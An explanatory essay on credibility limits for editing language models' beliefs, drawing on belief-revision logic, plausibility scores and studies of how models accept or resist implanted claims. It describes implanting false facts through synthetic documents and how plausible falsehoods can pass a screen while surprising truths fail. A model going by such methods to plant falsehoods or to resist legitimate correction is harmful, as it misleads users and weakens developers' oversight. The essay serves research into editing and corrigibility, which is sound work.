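# What language models lose by refusing implausible edits: rejected truths, entrenched errors and plausible falsehoods

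## What a credibility limit on edits is, and the two errors it can make

A credibility limit on edits is a rule for changing what a language model treats as true. The model, or a program that screens its edits, accepts a proposed change only if the change seems plausible given what the model already holds. Otherwise the model stays the same. The idea comes from belief revision, a branch of logic about how a rational agent should take in new information, and logicians developed it long before chatbots existed.

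A credibility limit is appealing because people will try to feed falsehoods to any widely used system, and many of those falsehoods are absurd. But true claims can be surprising too. Governments fall overnight, and clinical trials sometimes overturn standard treatments. A rule that checks every claim against old knowledge may reject these truths along with the absurd falsehoods, and may accept falsehoods that sound ordinary.

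### How a model holds facts, and how people change them

A large language model picks up facts by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe this process as lossy compression of text into weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. They trained small models on invented biographies, so that a model could reliably predict a person's birthplace only if it had learned something about that person. The models first learned which birthplaces were common overall, then stopped improving for a time before they began to link particular birthplaces to particular names. When such a model recalls a fact, early attention layers, which move information between words, first combine the parts of a name into one representation. Feed-forward layers then act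 as a lookup table from names to attributes, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it correctly, and that this link appears early in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Models therefore tend to recall facts less reliably when little has been written about the subject.

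A model's facts also go out of date, because its weights stay fixed while the world changes after the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff they put at September 2022, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel, but the right answer was Luis Enrique. Standard measures of correctness, uncertainty and consistency scored 0.49 to 0.56 at separating changed facts from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93, so the models carry some trace of which facts have probably changed, but it does not show up as doubt. A model can hold an out-of-date belief as firmly as a current one,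 which makes it harder for a correction to pass a credibility limit.

An edit is a deliberate change to what a model treats as true, made through its weights or standing instructions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply models take up implanted facts, compared three ways of making such edits.

Developers can try to make a model treat a claim as true in three ways. The easiest is to write the claim into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Another is to find the weights that seem to store an association and overwrite them, so that the model gives the optimal temperature for baking a cake as 450F instead of 350F. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) names MEMIT and AlphaEdit as representative of these locate-then-edit methods and criticizes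 them for concentrating on simple subject–relation–object facts. The third way is to train the model further. In synthetic document finetuning, the version Slocum and colleagues used, one model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat the claim as true, and the developer trains the target model on them.

According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), any change to a model's weights inevitably affects other knowledge in the model, including earlier edits. Zucchet and colleagues found that training models on new individuals quickly corrupted their knowledge of the old ones. A bad edit can therefore damage other knowledge as well as add a falsehood, which is a reason to check edits before making them.

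### The rule

The classical theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows from them. Revising K by a new sentence p means adding p and removing enough other sentences to keep the set consistent; the result is K ∗ p. One of the theory's basic requirements, the success postulate, is that p always belongs to K ∗ p, so the agent ends up believing any new sentence it receives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision, since an agent may well find some statements so implausible that nothing could make her believe them.

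Theories that drop the postulate go under the heading of non-prioritized revision. The version that matters here is credibility-limited revision, from Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*. They observed that actual agents often reject what they hear, and they gave the agent a set C of credible sentences:

K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C; otherwise K ∘ p = K.

*Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) remarks that one would expect to recover the classical theory if every sentence counts as credible. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes sentences outside C, the set of credible sentences, as "too remote" from the agent's beliefs to entertain. A related rule of Makinson's rejects any sentence that contradicts a list of protected core beliefs.

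Two features of the rule matter for language models. It is all or nothing. Hansson and colleagues imagine hearing that Australia has a living dinosaur and also a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. The dinosaur is incredible, so the conjunction is too, and the agent who refuses it learns nothing about the tree. An edit in the form of a long document bundles claims in just this way. (A variant, selective revision, lets the agent keep the believable part.)

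The rule also treats every input as information about a world that doesn't change. Logicians distinguish revision, where the agent learns more about how things are, from update, where things have changed. Most outdated facts call for update. Someone can believe both that Tom Wolf governed Pennsylvania in 2022 and that Josh Shapiro governed it in 2024, provided the beliefs are dated. A screen that ignores dates will wrongly treat them as contradictory. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends the credibility limit to update, applying it separately to each state of the world that the agent considers possible.

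The logic does not supply the set C of credible sentences, so anyone building a screen, meaning a working mechanism that applies a credibility limit, has to get C from somewhere else. The logic also does not test whether the sentences in C are true, because it deals with consistency.

### Scoring plausibility in a model

The obvious way to define C is to use the model itself. A claim's prior plausibility is how likely the model rates it before being given any evidence, and C can be the set of claims whose plausibility is above some cut-off. But there are several ways to measure this plausibility.

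One way to measure a sentence's plausibility is log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Each extra token lowers the sum, so longer sentences tend to score lower. A second measure, perplexity, corrects for length by averaging. It is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token, and a higher value means a more surprising text. If every token in a ten-token sentence has probability one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A twenty-token sentence with the same token probabilities also has perplexity 4, though its total probability is about a million times smaller. A third way is to ask the model to rate the sentence's plausibility, say from 1 to 7.

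These scores can disagree. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, log-probability favoured the more plausible sentence in 73% of pairs, and the 1-to-7 rating did so in 61%. Asking the model directly which sentence was more plausible did best, at 84%, while asking a yes-or-no question about each sentence did no better than chance. A screen may not be able to use the direct comparison, because the only alternative to an edit is usually the belief it would replace. Across models, log-probability was the more consistent measure, though it also varies with word frequency, length and how the tokenizer splits words.

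Slocum and colleagues found a similar gap for the 24 false claims they implanted. The model's own rating only weakly predicted how well implanting a claim would work, while a score from its log-probabilities on multiple-choice answers accounted for around 60% of the variation on most measures.

Worse, a screen based on log-probability can score a falsehood highly because its words fit the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about odd but possible events with sentences about impossible ones. When the impossible sentence contained a word that fitted the topic, no model tested beat chance. "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" could score above the same sentence ending in "explorer", because brakes are related to cars. The models were of the Llama 3 generation and newer ones may do better, but smaller models often beat larger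 ones.

Stated confidence also has problems. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that on hard ten-option exam questions, models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same items. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which signal looks better can depend on how the two are compared. The choice of confidence score partly determines which claims the model will refuse.

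### The two errors

Whatever score it uses, a screen either accepts or refuses a claim, and the claim is either true or false. The examples below assume that the model's training ended before the events they describe.

| | The screen accepts | The screen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Correct acceptance: Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania | False rejection: the Assad regime in Syria fell in December 2024 |
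| The claim is false | False acceptance: Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Correct refusal: gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Nobody has run a screen on these four claims, and a different cut-off could change whether any of them passes. But the last three come from Slocum and colleagues, who sorted their false claims by how plausible a model would find them. They class the inverse cube law as egregious. They put the claim about BRICS, a group of emerging economies that Indonesia in fact joined that month, in a class of claims that models often find plausible before any editing.

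The Assad example shows that the two errors can occur together, on the same question. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events from after the cutoff. These tended to be surprising, so the false versions, in which the events never happened, looked more likely beforehand than the true ones. On pairs like that, a screen based on plausibility ranks the plausible falsehood above the surprising truth. The selection was deliberate, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are among the edits a developer would want to make.

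A false rejection does extra harm when the refused claim would have corrected a mistake, because the mistake then survives as an entrenched error. The logical rule does not determine how often either error occurs or where the cut-off should be, given the harm each one does, because these are matters of probability.

### Whether a model should refuse at all

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe twelve open problems, two of which conflict here. One is complete corrigibility. A corrigible system is one that humans can correct even when it has an incentive to stay as it is. They write that if they wanted a model to adopt a universally trusted belief, it should do so "no matter how antithetical" the belief was to its existing ones. They worry that nobody can say what else should change after such an edit. If a model is edited to believe that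 the moon is made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Even so, they want editing methods to work on a model's core beliefs, with a possible exception for assertions like 2 + 2 = 5.

The other problem is that edit requests lack context. A typical request in the research datasets is a bare pair, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", without the source, evidence or surrounding conversation that people rely on when they decide whether to change their minds. Some users of public chatbots will certainly want them to adopt false information, and Hase and colleagues think a model may sometimes stay more truthful by doubting what it is told. They point out that evaluations of editing do not separate the cases where a model should defer from those where it should resist.

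The word "trusted" reconciles the two positions. When the source of an edit is known to be good, a credibility limit can do little except reject truths. If nothing is known about the source, plausibility is a poor substitute for that information because it depends only on the claim, not on who is making it. Other designs use the source directly. For example, the rule in Singh (2026), *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, caps the trust in a new entry based on where it came from, though it applies to a separate memory store rather than the model's weights. A developer who edits a model usually knows where the new fact came from, but the edit request doesn't include that information. It could be added without asking the model to judge whether the fact sounds right.

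Existing models already resist some claims without a designed screen. Hase and colleagues cite work in which users talked chatbots into some falsehoods but not others. This resistance is a by-product of training and has no explicit cut-off that an operator could lower. It can also be partial, in that a model may use an implanted claim in one setting and reject it in another. A designed screen accepts or rejects each edit once, before it is made, and the operator can read the score and overrule a refusal.

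Almost all the evidence on what models lose by refusing edits concerns either resistance that nobody designed or how low a probability models assign to true text. No published study seems to have tested a designed screen on matched true and false edits. The existing evidence is still relevant to such a screen, which would take its plausibility scores from the same weights and would tend to reject the same claims. It is a weaker guide to how many true edits a given screen would reject, because that depends on the cut-off its designer chooses.

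## How a refusal rule can make an error permanent

Suppose a model holds a false belief and a developer proposes the correction. Under a credibility limit, the model either accepts the correction or keeps its beliefs unchanged, a property that *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) calls "relative success". If the set C of credible sentences never changes and the correction lies outside it, the model will reject the correction every time the developer proposes it, because each rejection leaves both its beliefs and C as they were.

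A language model whose edits are screened for plausibility could end up in this position. Refusing an edit leaves the weights unchanged, so a plausibility score computed from those weights stays the same, and the same sentence fails again. Accepting a different edit might raise the correction's score, but that isn't guaranteed. An operator can lower the cut-off, train a new model or overrule the screen. The logic has a place for overruling, since *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* interprets the ordinary revision operation inside the rule as what the agent would do if it had to accept the sentence. The error is permanent in the sense that repeating the correction will never fix it while the rule stays in force.

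Attaching the evidence to a correction p doesn't help it get accepted. Logicians usually treat a sentence as incredible if it implies something incredible, and "p, as three trials have shown" implies p. Probability works the same way, since a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. Perplexity differs because it is an average, so a surprising sentence in a long, ordinary document may be accepted whether it is true or false. An agent might accept the three trials if someone reports them without the conclusion. But Hansson and colleagues also discuss a condition called regularity, which requires an agent's beliefs after any revision to contain only credible sentences. An agent that meets this condition could accept all three trials and still never conclude that p.

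### A protected core and two findings

Under David Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, an agent refuses only what contradicts its core beliefs, which Hansson and colleagues describe as themselves immune to revision. Most single observations are consistent with most general beliefs, so the agent accepts nearly everything it hears, but it can still keep a false core belief forever.

In an invented case, the agent's core belief is that no bird species nests on both of two islands. This is false, because grey petrels nest on both. An ornithologist sends in her findings.

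1. She reports that grey petrels nest on the east island. This is consistent with the core belief, so the agent accepts it. The agent's beliefs include everything that follows from them, so it now also believes that grey petrels do not nest on the west island.
2. She reports that grey petrels nest on the west island. The rule compares this report with the core belief alone, and the two are consistent, so the agent accepts it. Now it has to give something up, because the core belief and the two reports can't all be true. The core is immune and the west report has just come in, so the east report goes. The agent now believes that grey petrels do not nest on the east island.
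3. She sends the east report again. The agent accepts it and drops the west report.

This can go on indefinitely, because the agent never holds both halves of the evidence against its core belief at once. If the ornithologist combines them and reports that grey petrels nest on both islands, the agent ignores her because the report directly contradicts the core belief. The same happens if it takes ten findings together to refute a core belief, since the agent can hold any nine of them but not all ten.

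Someone auditing this agent one report at a time would see it accept every separate finding, all of them true. Its false rejection rate on those findings would be zero, but the error would remain. Testing a screen on one edit at a time could therefore miss this kind of failure.

The trap requires the core to be protected from the consequences of accepted reports as well as from direct contradiction. In the general version that Hansson and colleagues define, the core only determines which sentences are accepted. At step 2 the agent could then keep both reports and drop the core belief, and so believe something it would have refused if told directly. A further condition, strong regularity, rules this out by requiring the agent to keep believing every sentence whose negation is not credible. A screen that checks edits before training is closer to the general version, since it has no control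 over how the training then affects other beliefs. A developer who also trained the model to hold selected beliefs steady would add the protection the trap requires.

A screen can protect core beliefs even if nobody has specified them. Hansson and colleagues prove that any credible set meeting a few conditions works exactly like a set of core beliefs, made up of every sentence whose negation the agent would refuse. These would include the agent's confident mistakes. A plain probability cut-off doesn't quite meet the conditions, one of which is that when "A or B" passes, at least one of A and B must pass too. With a cut-off of 5%, two rival claims at 3% each would both fail, but "one or the other" would pass at 6%. So a cut-off leaves a few ways an agent might learn that it was wrong.

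### Letting a refused claim gain ground

The obvious repair is to let a claim gain plausibility even when it is refused. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008), in *Improvement Operators*, introduced rules under which an agent may not believe a new sentence immediately but finds it more plausible each time, and believes it after enough repetitions. Booth, Fermé and colleagues (2014), in *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, combined this idea with a credibility limit. If a sentence is credible, the agent revises its beliefs to include it, as usual. If it isn't, the agent's beliefs don't change, but the sentence becomes more plausible.

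Their operator adjusts a ranking of possible worlds, which are grouped into levels of plausibility. The agent believes whatever holds in every world on the most plausible level, and counts a sentence as credible if it holds in at least one world in the top few levels. In their example, Bob lives under a dictatorship and doubts that demonstrations achieve anything. The worlds in which people demonstrate and gain freedom, democracy or both start on the fourth level, and only the first two levels count as credible. When demonstrations succeed in the fictional country of Cosivia, those worlds rise to the third level. A success in Guyostan raises them to the second, so the claim that demonstrations work becomes credible, though Bob still doesn't believe it. He comes to believe it after a third success, in Austropia.

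This would free an agent whose mistake lay outside a fixed credible set. But the operator's first postulate, iterative success, guarantees that the agent will believe any consistent sentence after enough repetitions, whether or not it is true. Three invented news stories would have changed Bob's beliefs just as much as three real ones. Booth and colleagues motivate the design by imagining reports from reliable and independent sources, but the operator takes in only sentences, so three copies of one press release count the same as three witnesses. The credible set in their worked operator also never shrinks, so an attacker who gets one falsehood accepted leaves the agent with a looser screen than before.

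A developer could count independent sources instead of repetitions. Because a refused edit doesn't change the weights, the developer would need a separate record of which claims the screen has refused, how often, and who proposed them. They would also need a way to tell independent sources from one person with many accounts. Requiring more repetitions is simpler, but it favours whoever can repeat a claim most easily, which will often be the attacker, while a true report about an obscure place may appear only once.

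### Which policies reach the truth

Formal learning theory can help work out how such rules harm learning in the long run. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) consider an agent trying to identify the actual world from a set of possible ones. The agent ranks the worlds by plausibility before it sees any data, then receives an endless series of observations, one at a time. It succeeds if, after finitely many observations, it settles on the actual world and never changes its answer. A belief-revision policy is universal if, with a suitable initial ranking, it succeeds on every problem that any method could solve.

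They compared three policies:

- Conditioning deletes every world in which the new observation is false.
- Lexicographic revision deletes nothing. It moves all the worlds that fit the observation ahead of all those that don't.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the fitting worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.

Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, but minimal revision is not. The petrels provide a counterexample. Suppose there are three possible worlds, in which grey petrels nest on the east island only, on the west island only, or on both, and observers can find nests but can never establish that there are none. The both-islands world has to start last in the ranking, because if it started level with the east-only world or ahead of it, and the birds really nested only in the east, no observation would ever count against it.

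Suppose the birds nest on both islands. Under conditioning, a nest found on one island eliminates the world where birds nest only on the other, so after a nest is found on each, only the true world remains. Under minimal revision, the world where birds nest only on the island with the latest find ranks first, and the both-islands world stays last however many nests turn up. Changing as little as possible each time is therefore enough to produce the two-finding trap, even in an agent with no protected core. This should worry anyone who edits models, because developers generally want an edit to disturb as little else as possible.

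The positive results rest on the strong assumptions that all observations are true and that every true observation eventually arrives. The initial ranking also has to suit the problem. For some problems with infinitely many worlds, this requires a strange ranking with an endless sequence of worlds, each more plausible than the last. Finally, the actual world has to be among those the agent considers. A screen that fully protects a false core belief breaks this last assumption because it excludes every world in which that belief is false, including the actual one, and no amount of data can then correct the error.

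False observations are a reason for caution, because an agent that believes everything irrevocably can also make an error permanent. Conditioning deletes the actual world as soon as one false observation comes in and cannot restore it. Lexicographic revision remains universal if there are finitely many errors and a later observation corrects each one. In this setting, the best policy is to accept claims readily but keep the ability to reverse them. An attacker who never stops introducing errors would violate the requirement that errors be finite.

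According to *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025), minimal revision succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of observations that singles it out. With finitely many worlds, this condition holds if the agent can observe absences as well as presences, and it is then enough to start by ranking all worlds as equally plausible. For two independent yes-or-no questions, which give four possible worlds, no other starting ranking works, and a pretrained model is far from treating all worlds as equally plausible. Even with an equal ranking, errors can make minimal revision fail. Baccini and colleagues construct a stream with two false observations, both corrected later, that leaves the truth permanently tied with a falsehood.

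In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) proved that all three policies solve strictly fewer problems once they are made stubborn. Each proposition gets a stubbornness number, which sets how many times an agent must hear contrary evidence before it revises. They note that engineers sometimes require repetition on purpose, as when a login system allows three password attempts before it locks the account. The proof uses a stream in which each true observation appears exactly once, so an agent that needs repetition never revises.

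The loss disappears if every truth recurs without end. News about a head of state recurs often enough to convince a stubborn agent, but a village council's decision may appear in one newspaper on one day. In random trials with about five worlds and twelve possible observations, ordinary conditioning found the truth 94% to 98% of the time, lexicographic revision 97% to 99%, and minimal revision 77% to 82%. Stubborn versions of these methods did worse.

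### Trusting the sources that agree

Counting independent sources also requires a way to tell good sources from bad. This is fairly easy when the outcomes become known, as when a clinic compares pregnancy test results with actual pregnancies. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, study the harder case where an agent can only compare a report with what it already believes. In their example, Anna believes that vaccines do not cause autism and sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that they do. It seems reasonable for Anna to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought the acquaintance reliable, also to believe the claim a little more. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found in experiments that people adjust their trust this way without prompting.

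This sounds gentler than a credibility limit, since the agent never turns a report away. It can do more damage. In a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, an agent gives a claim a probability b and has a spread of opinion about how reliable its source is, where 1 means always right, 0.5 means no better than a coin toss and 0 means always wrong. Call the average of that spread t. When the source asserts the claim, the agent's new probability comes from Bayes' rule:

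new b = t × b / (t × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b))

The agent also updates its beliefs about the source's reliability. It multiplies the weight on each possible reliability x by a factor proportional to x × b + (1 − x) × (1 − b), so low values of x gain weight when b is small.

Suppose the claim is true but the agent gives it a probability of only 0.10. The agent starts with a spread averaging 0.67, the same one that *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) uses for its agents. One source then asserts the claim repeatedly. The equations give the following.

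| Reports so far | Belief, if trust changes | Average trust | Belief, if trust stays at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The third report lowers the agent's belief. By then average trust has fallen below one half, so the agent thinks the source is wrong more often than right and treats its reports as evidence for the opposite. Belief therefore rises briefly and then falls as more true reports arrive, whereas a credibility limit would have kept it at 0.10 throughout. This reversal depends on letting the agent suspect systematic error. In a rival model by Bovens and Hartmann, an unreliable source answers at random, so an unwelcome report can lose its value as evidence but can't count against the claim.

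The policy protects whatever the agent believed at the start, true or false, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If the claim were false and the source a persistent liar, the table would be the same, but the agent that changed its trust in the source would end up right.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested the policy in simulations. Each agent started with a trust of 0.66 in its source and received ten reports about one true-or-false claim. For each combination of source reliability and base rate (how often the claim is true), they averaged the squared error of the final beliefs over 1,000 runs. They compared agents that changed their trust with agents that kept it fixed, and both with an ideal agent that knew the source's true reliability.

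Agents that changed their trust in sources ended up with similar errors to agents that kept it fixed, and did slightly worse when the sources were good. Neither kind could cope with sources that were wrong more often than right. When the agents' starting belief matched the true base rate, those that changed their trust did somewhat better, though errors stayed high for both kinds across much of the range. Merdes (2018) writes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for these simulations, that changing trust can beat a fixed guess about reliability if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough.

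Von Sydow and colleagues had 50 agents in a network pass on claims they were confident of, over 50 rounds. Agents whose trust could change moved towards the truth faster at first. Agents with fixed trust then caught up, and visibly overtook them when sources were right 66% of the time. In some runs the network with changing trust split into lasting camps, probably because agents took messages from the other side as evidence for their own side. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, found that such polarisation arises even among agents that care only about accuracy, and grows with the size of the network.

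A screen that lowered a source's rating for each implausible edit it proposed would follow the same policy. Ratings would fall fastest for the people correcting the model's most confident mistakes. Developers can avoid this loop by rating sources only on edits whose truth someone has independently checked.

### From ideal agents to neural networks

Unlike language models, all of these agents keep an explicit list of possibilities and follow their revision rule exactly, and the logicians' agents also believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A neural network might give answers that fit the core belief in one conversation and answers that fit both petrel reports in another. It would then avoid the two-finding trap, because it would not have to drop one report to accept the other. But it might also never combine the reports to conclude that the core belief is false, in which case the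 error would survive for a different reason.

Proofs that an agent gets stuck carry over to networks better than proofs that it succeeds. Lexicographic revision reaches the truth because it reorders possible worlds in a precise way, and training a network on more documents is not guaranteed to do that. The argument about a fixed screen assumes only that refusing an edit changes nothing and that the score depends only on the weights and the sentence. A designer can check both assumptions. Making the model a better reasoner would not solve the problem, because even perfect reasoners get stuck under a fixed screen.

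Success in the limit also sets no deadline for reaching the truth, so a universal policy may hold a false belief for as long as anyone uses the model. None of the proofs establishes how many errors in an actual model a screen would make impossible to correct.

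## Counting lost truths against blocked falsehoods

The harm a screen does depends on how many truths and falsehoods it refuses and how much each mistake matters. A plausibility screen doesn't take into account the evidence for a claim, and Bayes' rule shows how much that omission can matter.

### What the evidence adds

Let p be a claim and e the evidence for it, such as a report from a particular source. Bayes' rule gives the probability of p in light of e:

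P(p | e) = P(e | p) × P(p) / P(e)

The rule for "not p" has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(p | e) / P(not p | e) = [P(p) / P(not p)] × [P(e | p) / P(e | not p)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a model gives a claim a prior of 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The evidence raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, but a screen that refuses everything with a prior below 1% will still refuse the claim. Now suppose a false claim has a prior of 30%, and the only evidence for it is an anonymous post that its writer would have published whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 30%, and the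 screen accepts the claim because its prior is above 1%.

A cut-off based only on a claim's prior probability would make sense if every edit came with equally strong evidence. Suppose a developer wants to accept any claim that is more likely true than false, and sets the cut-off at 1%. Raising a claim from 1% to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, so the developer is in effect assuming that every edit comes with evidence of that strength. The screen will then refuse some claims below 1% that have stronger evidence and are probably true, and accept some above 1% that have weaker evidence and are probably false.

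Weak evidence can also add up. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher John Earman shows that independent witnesses can make a very improbable event credible even if each is unreliable, as long as each is more likely to report the event when it happened than when it didn't. If each witness reports it 90% of the time when it happened and 60% of the time when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 per witness, but eighteen witnesses who all report it make a 1-in-1,000 claim more likely than not.

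A model can learn to consider both a source's reliability and its own confidence, at least when the reliability is given as a number. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions with two possible answers. A source contradicted the model's answer and stated how often it was right. With only two answers, Bayes' rule implies that the model should switch exactly when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. After training, the model switched more often as the stated reliability rose, and it required a higher reliability when it was more confident in its own answer.

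Models have more trouble judging a source's reliability when they aren't given a number for it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

A model that correctly accepts an edit may still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Hase and colleagues, who treat Bayesian updating as the gold standard for edits, trained a model from scratch on generated sentences in which some facts made others more likely. For example, studying at a school of architecture made someone more likely to be an architect. They could therefore calculate the exact probabilities a Bayesian would assign after each edit, and the edited model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

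### Hume and Price on improbable reports

Eighteenth-century philosophers argued about whether a claim's improbability should count against the people who report it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume argued against believing testimony for miracles. People learn from experience both how nature behaves and how often witnesses tell the truth, so he weighed one body of experience against the other. A miracle violates a law of nature, which rests on experience without exceptions. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous still. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the event had happened. He would always reject the less probable of the two, which he called "the greater miracle".

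Hume applied the same reasoning to merely unusual events. He thought that testimony for an event loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is. Millican (2025) recounts in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that Hume even held that an Indian prince reasoned "justly" in refusing to believe the first reports of water freezing. The prince made a false rejection by using his experience of one climate to judge a claim about another. Millican notes that the example suggests nobody should ever accept testimony about surprising new phenomena, which would make scientific progress impossible.

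The best reply came from Richard Price, the minister who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that Price did that work partly to refute Hume on miracles. In his *Four Dissertations* (1767), which Earman reprints in part, Price pointed out that people constantly and rightly believe reports of events that were very improbable beforehand. He imagined a newspaper that is correct two times out of three and reports nine unusual events, such as a birth of triplets or a person alive in their hundredth year. A reader who rejected all nine, because each was rarer than a newspaper error, would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. Lotteries are a stronger example, since any particular result is very improbable, yet everyone believes the announcement.

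In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace did the arithmetic for cases in which a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports something with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

| What the witness reports | Chance of a true report | Chance of the same report being false | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79 came out of an urn holding 1,000 numbers | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
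| The same, but the witness has a stake in number 79 and names it in one lie out of nine | 9 in 10,000 | 111 in 10,000 | 7.5% |
| A white ball came out of an urn holding 999 black balls and one white | 9 in 10,000 | 999 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Every row has the same prior, but the rows differ in how easily the witness could have made this particular report falsely. A disinterested witness who gets the number wrong could name any of 999 wrong numbers and will rarely pick 79, so the likelihood ratio is nearly 9,000. A witness who is wrong about a black ball can only call it white, so the ratio is 9.

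Price's reply therefore covers claims that are improbable because they pick out one possibility among many, provided that the source has no special reason to pick that one. Examples are exact vote counts, dates and the name of a town's new mayor. Price accepted the condition about motives, saying that we would readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but hesitate over number 1, which is just as likely but makes a better story. We would also doubt someone who knew that a bet had been placed on a number and then reported that it had won.

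Price was wrong about yes-or-no claims, though. He thought that if an honest witness errs one time in ten, whatever they report is nine times as likely to be true as false, even if they report that someone drew the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. The chance of a true report of a black ball is 0.9% and the chance of a false one is 9.9%, so such a report would be right only one time in twelve. Earman, who thinks Hume's essay is an abject failure, also disagrees with Price here.

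Under Millican's repair of Hume's rule, testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report of that particular event, from that kind of source, would be less probable than the event itself. The claim that the Assad regime had fallen was a surprising yes-or-no claim, but established news agencies very rarely announce the fall of a government that is still in power. False reports of miracle cures, by contrast, are common. A screen that gave both claims the same prior would treat them the same way, though the evidence for the regime's fall is far stronger.

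In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, each possible result has a prior probability of 0.1%, so a model with a fixed 1% cut-off would reject all of them, including the true one. A developer could avoid this by comparing each claim with its rivals, since ticket 79 is no less likely to win than ticket 80, but this doesn't help with surprising yes-or-no claims.

Hume quoted a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". Earman separates two readings of this. The first, which is true, is that for any fallible witness, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. The second is that some stories are too improbable for any possible witness to make credible, which is false unless the story's prior is exactly zero. A screen with a fixed cut-off on the prior in effect applies the second reading, because it rejects every edit below the cut-off, however reliable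 the source.

Hume applied his strictest rule to religious miracles, and language models seem to apply a similar double standard. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), when an informant had a good record of forecasting river levels, five of six models trusted them more about other natural causes, but not about spirits. That may be sensible, because a good forecasting record may be little evidence of knowledge about spirits. But it means a likelihood ratio supplied by a model can depend on the subject of a claim as well as its source.

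### A thousand edits

Suppose people propose 1,000 edits to a model, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. The screen rejects 10% of the true edits and 60% of the false ones. At these invented rates, it blocks 60 false edits but also rejects 90 true ones.

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| True edits | 810 | 90 |
| False edits | 40 | 60 |

The screen is six times as likely to refuse a false edit as a true one, but most of the edits it refuses are true because so many more true edits were proposed. A developer who checked only the accepted edits would see an improvement, since falsehoods make up 4.7% of them, compared with 10% of the proposals, but would miss the 90 true edits that the screen refused.

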